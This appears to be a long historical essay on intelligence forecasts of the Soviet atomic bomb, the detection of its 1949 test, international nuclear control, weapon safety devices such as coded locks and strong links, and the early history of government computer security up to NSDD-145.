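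In its 1948 memorandum, published by Atomic Archive, the CIA admitted that it could not establish how far the Soviet project had got. It therefore projected Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience, then allowed for Soviet handicaps, of which a shortage of uranium seemed the greatest. Britain and the United States had bought up the rich ores outside America, and Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Analysts calculated from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They also believed that Western export controls had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment. By 1946, however, Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

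An engineer reported that a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium from its ore. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. A source at the works then supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 intelligence analysts acknowledged that this seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because known Soviet uranium reserves could not supply them. They trusted old surveys of those reserves over a well-placed source whose production figures matched wartime aerial photographs.

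The same June report contained the best forecast of the series. Its worst case, based on the Soviets advancing at the American pace, gave a date of January 1950, four months after the actual test. The American timetable was thus a fairly good guide, although Steury blames the analysts for relying on it. Most of the error came from the extra years they added for lack of uranium.

### What the spies contributed

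Soviet agents had penetrated the American project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, who gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. The CIA knew of some of the spying but held until at least July 1950 that it had not helped the Soviet programme. When Senator Edwin Johnson asked in Congress how the Soviets could have hit on the best method without help, Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, credited the quality of Soviet science. Fuchs's arrest a few months later revealed that spying was much of the explanation.

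Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, their test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still about two years or more before the CIA's estimate of mid-1953. Spying therefore explains at most about half of the CIA's error. The Soviets could also draw on captured German specialists and the Americans' published history of their bomb project, and they knew that a bomb would work.

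The agency's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton blames the dismantling of Groves's wartime intelligence organisation and argues that historians have too readily excused the failure by pointing to Soviet secrecy. The evidence about the Bitterfeld calcium supports his argument. But his comparison gives the wartime effort too much credit, since Goudsmit could follow an army into German laboratories and nobody could do that in the Soviet Union.

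### Catching the debris

Lewis Strauss, a financier who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947, did the most to ensure that Americans would notice a Soviet test. That April he suggested that continuously monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to detect one. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, assumed that somebody was already doing this. A few telephone calls showed that nobody was, and in September General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the air force.

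Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, thought it hopeless to try to detect bomb tests by collecting airborne debris. He believed the debris from a bomb exploded high in the air would be too fine and too thinly spread to catch. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, in Invention & Technology, describes how Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, calculated in March 1948 that the vaporised metal would condense into larger grains as it cooled. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved Henriques right. Filters thousands of miles away collected tiny metal spheres, while instruments for detecting sound and ground tremors did poorly.

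The forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 made it harder to get money for detection. One intelligence official complained that the optimistic finding would lull people into a false sense of security. In an insiders' account for the CIA's journal, Northrup and Rock record that a Pentagon research board cut the first year's request from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million. Regular patrols still began in spring 1949. Weather aircraft carried paper filters that trapped airborne particles, and technicians measured each filter's radioactivity after the aircraft landed. The first 111 alerts all had natural causes.

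On 3 September 1949, a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 radioactive counts per minute, triggering Alert 112. The air force had lowered its alarm level from 100 to 50 only a month before, but a second filter from the same aircraft gave 153, which would have exceeded the old level too. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters and separated the fission products, such as barium, cerium and molybdenum. An explosion creates these isotopes all at once in known proportions, and each then decays at its own fixed rate. If two of them started in the ratio R₀ and the sample contains them in the ratio R, the sample's age is

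t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ is the decay rate of the isotope that decays faster and λ₂ that of the slower one. Suppose the first halves every four days and the second hardly changes. A sample with a quarter of the original ratio is then eight days old. The chemists repeated this for several isotopes. Matching dates meant a single explosion, whereas a reactor makes fission products over a long period and would give a spread of dates. Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, one hour too early.

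The navy had a cheaper method. Its scientists collected rain from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and added a chemical that made the fine particles sink. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that they asked for $80,000 for a network of such stations when the air force wanted $32 million for its flights. The plutonium in the Kodiak rain, together with the uranium in the debris, indicated a bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

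### Persuading Washington

Some senior officials found the evidence hard to accept. William Webster, who handled atomic matters for Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, had expected this and proposed that eminent scientists review the findings. By 14 September about 95 per cent of the experts believed that a test had taken place, but Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. Two days later the Pentagon research board, acting on a study begun in the spring, ordered a halt to further spending on detection. The air force had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

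Vannevar Bush chaired the review panel, which included Oppenheimer. On 19 September the panel questioned the analysts and heard from a British delegation. Ten days earlier American officials had alerted London that the cloud was approaching, at some risk of breaking the law on atomic secrets, which allowed Britain to collect its own samples. The panel agreed unanimously that the evidence was consistent with a bomb. Truman still had doubts the next day but announced the news on 23 September. He referred to an "atomic explosion", which Hewlett and Duncan think may have reflected his reservations.

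### The hydrogen bomb decision

Plans to expand bomb production were under way before the test. The test's most important effect was on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that would use a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing it in October 1949, and in November the commissioners also opposed it, by three to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have such a weapon. A State Department study found little reason to think that the Soviet Union would refrain from developing one.

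On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to The New York Review of Books, a secret order in March called for an all-out effort, and Soviet leaders made a parallel decision in the same months or earlier. Compton had reasoned similarly in 1942, assuming that a capable rival would build whatever it could. He was wrong about Germany, but the assumption held for the Soviet Union, which tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

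The Soviet atomic test also helped prompt NSC 68, a US government report from April 1950 that called for a large military build-up. Burr adds that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

### Why physical traces mattered

The agencies were best at establishing what had already happened. Less than three weeks after the first alert, they knew that a nuclear explosion had taken place and could date it to within a few days. Scientists had also judged well what was possible, and few had doubted that the Soviet Union could eventually build a bomb. Estimates of when a rival would succeed were poor, because the timing depended on decisions and resources that the rival could conceal, such as Germany's choice in 1942 or the opening of mines in the Urals. Compton and the CIA both relied instead on what they knew of the American programme. The resulting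 errors could overstate or understate a rival's progress, and American agencies later overestimated Soviet missile numbers and, in 2002, Iraq's weapons.

Debris was persuasive because nobody had to trust an informant or guess at Soviet intentions. Several laboratories could independently measure the same cloud and distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident, which mattered when the Secretary of Defense did not want to believe the conclusion. Physical evidence was less decisive for forecasts. The Bitterfeld calcium showed only that a large programme existed, and analysts could still dismiss it. The method also depended on the technology. An open-air nuclear test spreads distinctive isotopes across a hemisphere, but a laboratory growing pathogens normally releases nothing that a distant aircraft could detect. This is one reason the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long.

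## How were nuclear weapons brought under control, and how long did it take?

Nuclear weapons created two problems of control. Governments had to stop the bomb from spreading and setting off an arms race, and those that had it had to make sure that none of their weapons exploded by accident or without orders. Niels Bohr raised the first problem with Allied leaders in 1944, 24 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. American engineers sometimes had technical remedies for the second ready years before the armed forces installed them.

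### What Bohr and the Chicago scientists asked for

Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr's memorandum of July 1944 asked for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would inspect factories or dispose of existing bombs. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly led the president to think that Bohr might be a security risk.

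Bush and Conant, who ran American war research, had more influence. In September 1944 they advised Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could itself start a race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eleven months after those four years ended, so they judged the timing much better than the CIA later did.

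In June 1945 a committee at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory sent the government the Franck Report, named after its chairman, the physicist James Franck. He had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, and deeply regretted it, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. The main work on the bomb had moved elsewhere by then, so the Chicago scientists had time to think about what would follow.

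Franck's committee argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, so safety would depend on an international agreement. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. For the longer term, it suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. The government's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

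### An international owner for the dangerous stages

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. By March its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, had produced the most detailed American plan for international control.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was based on the view that inspection alone would fail. A country that ran its own enrichment plant could say the uranium was for power stations, and inspectors would have to catch it diverting some to bombs. The plan therefore gave the dangerous stages to a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own and mine the raw materials, run the plants that turned them into bomb fuel, and do research on both weapons and power. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then break the rules, and nobody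 would need to prove what it was for.

Countries could still run power reactors under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. It would also spread its own plants among many countries, so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil. The United States would hand over its information and plants in stages, and its bombs last. The plan set no date for it to stop making bombs.

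Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Baruch was acceptable to Congress. Baruch changed the plan before he presented it in June 1946. He left most mining and refining to private industry. He threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and denied the great powers a veto on atomic matters. He also made a survey of Soviet resources an early step, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves to bargain with, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

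Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

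Inspection would also have been a problem for any Soviet leader, not just Stalin. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports another explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

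American support was weak too. Many officials thought the US monopoly would last for years, partly because of the same mistake about Soviet uranium that threw off the CIA's forecasts, so an agreement seemed less urgent. Baruch then spent much of his effort on the veto, which hardly mattered because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, and the others could act with or without a vote.

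Baruch's blunders were probably the least important cause, since Stalin had made his decision before anyone wrote a detailed plan. Stalin's intentions and the problem of inspection are harder to separate, because even a more trusting Soviet leader would have had to worry about bombers. Historians know much less about the Soviet deliberations than about the American ones. Nobody tried Bohr's idea of approaching Moscow before the bomb existed. It might have created some goodwill, although Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

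Some people in the West preferred force. Generals including Curtis LeMay argued for stopping the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower revived the idea of international control in a weaker form. He proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Its inspectors check nuclear material that belongs to governments and companies, whereas the Authority that Oppenheimer's group had designed would have owned the world's mines and enrichment plants.

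The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, made these checks compulsory for most of the world. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join and keep their weapons but had to promise to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member gave up nuclear weapons, accepted IAEA inspection of its nuclear material and kept the right to civilian nuclear power.

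The system relies on the chokepoint of bomb fuel. Inspectors can concentrate on highly enriched uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them. For each plant they work out a balance, much as an accountant would:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant should match its records, but every measurement has some error. A plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent cannot rule out a loss of 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

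The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the arsenals of the five nuclear powers it recognised, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Inspectors at first looked mainly at sites that governments declared, which allowed Iraq to run a secret programme until the Gulf War of 1991. Members can also withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Uranium enrichment is still legal, so a country can come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules.

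Laser enrichment may weaken the chokepoint further, because a compact and efficient process would be easier to hide than the older plants. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that when General Electric bought the rights to a laser process in 2006, few people even in the nuclear industry took much notice, because decades of laser research had produced nothing profitable.

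Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that agreement became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both benefited from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Baruch's earlier plan had asked the weaker side to accept its weaker position. The later agreement permanently divided nuclear from non-nuclear states, and critics object that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, or controls on advanced chips, would create a similar division.

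### One-point safety and coded locks

As a safeguard, crews kept the nuclear core, or capsule, of early American bombs apart from the explosive until they needed it. From 1957 the armed forces received sealed-pit weapons, which had the plutonium permanently inside. Stevens, who was a safety engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, describes the change in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). At about the same time, the Air Force began to keep loaded bombers on ground alert, with the capsules of the older bombs already in the insertion machinery. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of this only when the hot capsules caused reliability problems.

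Sealed-pit weapons made one-point safety essential. In an implosion bomb, the explosive around the plutonium normally goes off at many points at once and squeezes the plutonium evenly. A crash or a bullet may set it off at only one point, which makes the squeeze uneven. A bomb is one-point safe if it produces almost no nuclear explosion when this happens. The weapons laboratories were testing for this in Nevada by late 1955 and changed their designs over the following years.

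In 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, quantified the requirement for one-point safety. If a weapon's explosive detonated at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The basic design had to meet this limit without added safety devices. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces his requirement. A weapon that met it could still scatter plutonium, and a 1960 Los Alamos study had found that one bomb's accidental detonation could affect others carried beside it.

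The permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming circuit, designed to prevent unauthorised use rather than accidents. Members of Congress toured NATO bases in December 1960 and afterwards criticised how American forces kept custody of weapons assigned to allied units. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, who accompanied them as scientific adviser, had recently attended a briefing at Sandia about an electromechanical switch that the engineer Donald Wilkes had invented as a safety device. A particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon would close the switch. Agnew realised that it could also keep a weapon locked until somebody supplied the code.

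The first lock kits were available to Air Force units in 1961. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons supporting NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work. The locks were adopted quickly because the hardware already existed when politicians took up the problem and the president's own advisers championed it.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

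In January 1961 a B-52 bomber lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One went through several of its arming steps as it came down by parachute, and landed with little damage. The other broke apart in a waterlogged field. The Air Force never recovered a part containing uranium and bought the right to stop anyone from digging there without permission. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

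Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better to such an accident. The kits were in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, it took the bombs off deployment until it had installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure in place at the time for checking whether the services made safety changes promptly. He could not describe the condition of the recovered bombs in his public history because a 1997 classification rule forbade adding anything to the official summary.

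In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. The explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the US Navy took almost three months to find and raise the fourth from the sea. In January 1968 a fire in the cabin brought down another B-52 on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and scattered plutonium.

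One-point safety held in all six of these detonations. The weak points were the explosive, which detonated too easily, and the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The Pentagon ended these flights in 1968. A panel appointed by the House Armed Services Committee found that no accident had dispersed plutonium from an American weapon in the 22 years since. In the short run, ending the flights seems to have improved safety more than any device did.

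### How long one remedy took

A crash or fire can send stray current through a bomb's wiring. If the current reaches the detonators in the right form, they set off the explosive at every point, as in a real attack, and one-point safety does not protect against this. In 1972 Sandia developed a design in which electricity can reach the firing components only through two tough switches called strong links. One closes only when the operator sends a specific coded signal, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A weak link in the same compartment fails in a fire and permanently breaks the circuit.

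Goldsboro had shown the danger in 1961. The first bomb with the new design, a version of the B61, entered service in 1977, and the government began to modify older weapons in 1984. The delays are then:

- from hazard to remedy: 1972 − 1961 = 11 years
- from remedy to the first new bomb: 1977 − 1972 = 5 years
- from remedy to the first older bombs: 1984 − 1972 = 12 years
- from hazard to the first older bombs: 11 + 12 = 23 years

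The engineers had a solution for more than half of those 23 years. In 1985 a presidential task group dated the solution to 1973 and called the wait until 1984 distressing. In 1990 the House panel was still asking for the new system to be installed in every weapon.

Some of the new B61 bombs had the device but not its protection. They were carried by F-4 fighters, which were too old to send the coded signal in flight. The loading crew could have sent it on the ground, but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch, so these bombs stood on alert with only one of their two safeguards working. Stevens argued against the bypass.

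| Remedy | Hazard identified | Remedy available | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | By 1955 | From the late 1950s, design by design | No single date; numerical standard in 1968 |
| Coded locks | December 1960 | 1960 | From 1961 in Europe |
| Strong and weak links | 1961 | 1972 | New bombs from 1977, older ones from 1984, unfinished in 1990 |

### Why the military resisted

Officers wanted weapons that would certainly work in a war, and every added switch is one more part that can fail. Their concern was partly justified, since the batteries and chargers for the first coded locks proved unreliable. Timing was also a problem, because a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the decision to attack is irrevocable, whereas a force on alert wants its weapons ready early.

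The controls also hurt military pride. Around 1960 Sandia was fitting warheads with switches that closed only if they sensed the weapon was in flight. People called them "goof-proofers" because they guarded against handlers' mistakes, and a Sandia manager was told bluntly that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Many in the military felt that civilians at the Atomic Energy Commission had forced the coded locks on them, and Stevens met officers who still resented it long afterwards.

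Safety measures also reduced weapons' performance and cost money. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary kind, which makes a warhead heavier. In 1983 the government chose a design without it for the W88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. The stockpile programme gave new weapons priority over improving old ones, which planners expected to retire soon, but many of the old ones stayed in service. Pentagon policy called for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", which allowed operational needs to come first.

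### Did a separate safety organisation make the difference?

Allen and Chan argue in their 2017 comparison that nuclear safety improved once an organisation existed for that purpose alone. Sandia's history partly supports this. In the early 1960s, its safety specialists worked in a section of the development staff that did not have "safety" in its title. Stevens writes that weapon designers did not fully appreciate the threat of accidents until about 1967, partly, in his view, because no office acted as their conscience.

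Sandia created a separate safety department in 1968 and 1969. Stevens was its first head, according to PBS's *The Accident Report*, and he and his colleague Bob Peurifoy were shocked to realise how vulnerable the weapons were. The design with strong and weak links followed within four years.

Stevens had an obvious interest in crediting the department he led, and other things changed in 1968. The Thule crash happened that January. In March, Walske gave engineers a target by setting the maximum acceptable probability of premature detonation at one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Engineers had also done a good deal of safety work before the department existed. In 1962 Sandia searched the entire stockpile for parts that radar and radio signals could set off, found one in the B27 bomb and replaced it.

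After 1972 the department had a solution but lacked the power to get it installed. Sandia formally questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft in 1974, but the modifications began only ten years later. The armed services chaired the joint groups that reviewed each weapon and supplied most of their members, which the House panel considered a conflict of interest. The panel proposed red teams with no ties to the designers and with direct access to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. A dedicated organisation therefore seems to have helped find remedies, but installing them also required authority over budgets and deployments.

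### Was it luck?

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, thought luck had helped prevent accidental nuclear explosions. He told colleagues in January 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion when aircraft crashed in North Carolina and Texas. The House panel noted that no accident had ever produced a nuclear yield, and it praised the services for their extreme care. But it warned against complacency, however successful "and lucky" the system had been.

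The accident record alone cannot show how safe the weapons were. The Pentagon's public list contains 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 2 per cent chance of one, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would still have been slightly better than even, since 0.98³² is about 0.52. The record is therefore compatible with a risk thousands of times higher than Walske's limit of one in a million. The design of the weapons is better evidence. At Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosive in some bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, as their designers intended. At Goldsboro, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion, so McNamara's description fits that case much better.

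### When rivals share safety technology

An accidental explosion in one country's nuclear arsenal could start a war, so rivals have a reason to help each other prevent accidents. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, which Hatz summarises, examines cases in which the United States cooperated or failed to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding finds that whether they cooperated depended on how complex the technology was and how much the countries trusted each other.

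Governments can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a weapon, in a conversation, but sharing a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work together, partly because much of the skill is tacit knowledge. Each side then risks revealing how its own weapons work. Trust is a plausible explanation for this kind of cooperation, but there are few cases, and it is hard to measure trust separately from the cooperation itself.

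### Dates for accident risk

| Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1958: Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, report on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised detonation | June 1960: a Pentagon directive sets up safety studies of nuclear weapon systems | 1959: a multimillion-dollar programme begins to fit sensing switches to warheads for Europe |

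These dates are for the danger that an accident or mistake could arm and fire a complete weapon. Tests of one-point safety had begun earlier. The response came before formal recognition because the engineers who saw the danger also designed the warheads and could start work without a directive.

The one-year delay between the warning and the 1959 programme understates how slowly the government acted, because that programme guarded mainly against mistakes in handling and not against the force of an air crash. The government set numerical standards for accidents ten years after the warning, and first modified older bombs with strong and weak links 26 years after it.

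## When did governments learn that computers could be attacked, and what did they do?

In April 1967, an American engineer publicly described how outsiders could break into shared computers, two years before the first machines joined the network that became the internet. The Pentagon set up a permanent organisation for computer security in 1981 and a joint command to defend its networks in 1998. During those years, hired testers, a student and two teenagers repeatedly broke into systems, which made the danger clear, but it was much harder to settle who was responsible for protecting the computers.

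### Ware's warning

Early computers ran one job at a time in a locked room. Staff could clear the memory and put away the tapes before the next job, so a guard at the door protected the data reasonably well. By the mid-1960s, engineers had developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches among many users' programs so quickly that each user hardly notices the others. Users worked at terminals that could be miles away. Time-sharing made better use of expensive machines, but it put different users' data in the same memory and relied on software to keep that data separate.

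Willis Ware, head of the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, examined the weak points of a typical shared computer system in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), a paper for a conference in Atlantic City. The circuits that confine each program to its own area of memory might fail. An operator could replace the supervising program with a doctored one. A maintenance engineer, who sees how the protections work while repairing the machine, could rewire it to bypass them. A spy could tap the telephone lines or pick up the radio energy that the equipment gives off. An ingenious user could alter the software to leave himself a private way in.

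Ware thought civilian computers would be harder to protect than military ones. Soldiers and defence contractors worked under security clearances and secrecy laws, while companies that shared a computer might have no common authority over them. He predicted that the owner of private data would pay for protection "only against the threat as he sees it".

Ware also advised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The agency's official history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), recounts that Ware telephoned the NSA's director to warn him that a hot new issue was coming. Many in the agency did not want to take it on. In June 1967 the Pentagon, which was buying more and more shared computers, asked its research agency to form a task force, which Ware chaired.

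The task force delivered the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that February. Its main conclusion was that engineers could build an acceptably secure system if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on protected lines, but could not yet build one that also served people without clearances over ordinary lines. The report also concluded that software safeguards alone would never be enough.

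Some of the attacks the task force described are still familiar. If every access code has four digits, an intruder can try numbers until one opens somebody's file. An illicit terminal on the line can intercept a user's sign-off signal, cancel it and carry on in that user's name. Programmers often leave "trap doors", hidden entry points for making changes, which they intend to close before the system goes into service. Other trap doors exist because the designers overlooked a rare combination of conditions. Operating systems, the master programs that run a computer, were already too large for anyone to test under every condition.

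The task force nonetheless wanted the Pentagon to use more shared computers. Existing rules prohibited them for classified work, but the task force argued that engineers could learn to secure such systems only by running some. Its members also admitted that everything in their report could be found in a good technical library. They classified it anyway, because readers might take it for official policy. It stayed classified for nine years, according to *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 2000), a note on the report's history.

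### What the tiger teams found

In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted approval for a computer that would hold files at several levels of secrecy, and asked other agencies to test it. The testers formed a tiger team, an early form of red team in which specialists try to break into a system at its owner's request. Johnson writes that an attacker at a distant terminal seized control of the whole system. The computer never got approval. Even so, the NSA's request for 67 computer security posts failed soon afterwards, partly because people still disagreed about whether the agency should do this work.

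British officials ran similar tests from 1976 to 1978, but their teams failed to achieve their main objectives. *Project Spaceman*, by Aldrich and Work, describes the teams' attacks on the ICL 2900, a British mainframe that the security service MI5 and the Ministry of Defence were installing. Peter Nutter, who ran the ministry's computer centre in Wiltshire, struggled to find attackers for his teams, since most qualified people were busy building the systems he wanted to test.

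This was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. The teams were not allowed to exploit known defects, and some other weak spots could be defended only because operating procedures were restrictive. Nutter himself worried about "sleepers", flaws that somebody might plant while writing the software. His centre asked MI5 to assess the threat, and officials disagreed about whether anyone could detect a sleeper.

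Roger Schell, a US Air Force colonel with experience of tiger teams, made a similar argument in 1979. He said that the ease with which these teams broke into real military computers hid a deeper problem. The teams looked for accidental flaws, but an enemy could plant one designed to escape detection and lie dormant until needed. Tiger teams could therefore prove that a system was weak but not that it was secure.

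Schell later became deputy director of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center, the first American organisation devoted to the subject. It opened on 1 January 1981, after Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, persuaded the NSA's director that someone had to take charge. It had a small staff, and the money for its building went to another project.

### Did a film change American policy?

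President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the evening of 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts that Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress the following Wednesday, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey replied, "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months later, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting communications and computers.

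The screenwriters had consulted Ware, worried that the military would not really leave such a computer open to telephone calls. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and on papers in the Reagan Library, and there is no good reason to doubt that the president asked the question. Its effect is less certain, because the NSA already had a mission to help protect private communications. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) quotes a directive that President Ford's administration issued in response to Soviet interception. President Carter issued another in 1977.

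A covering note on the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of NSDD-145, says that Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a small group to revise Carter's directive. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after the film opened, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The note does not mention the film. It says that the draft significantly changed the directive's scope by adding computers.

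Johnson also leaves the film out. He attributes the directive to deGraffenreid's colleagues, Soviet eavesdropping and fear of computer break-ins. His list of causes is not entirely reliable, because it includes the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, and Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. But an internal NSA memorandum supports his general account. In it, an adviser to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the memorandum under freedom of information law and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

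Vessey could answer so quickly because he gave the question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems. *WarGames* may well have helped Latham and his allies get computers into a policy they were already revising. The same summer also brought news of a real example, the "414s", a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere. A new directive would probably have appeared without the film, perhaps later and with less attention to computers.

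The 1970 report of Ware's task force already included a memorandum for the Secretary of Defense, so Kaplan overstates the screening's effect when he writes that it brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time.

### Congress takes half of it back

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final text of NSDD-145, warned that foreign countries were already extensively using technology to exploit electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It made the NSA's director "national manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards. The directive covered sensitive unclassified information as well as classified information. Officials were only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies.

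Civil liberties groups and several members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency this role in civilian government. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA tended "to classify everything". John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, drew further objections in October 1986 when he issued a broad policy on "sensitive, but unclassified" information, which critics feared would extend to private contractors. His successor withdrew the policy in March 1987 while negotiating with Congress.

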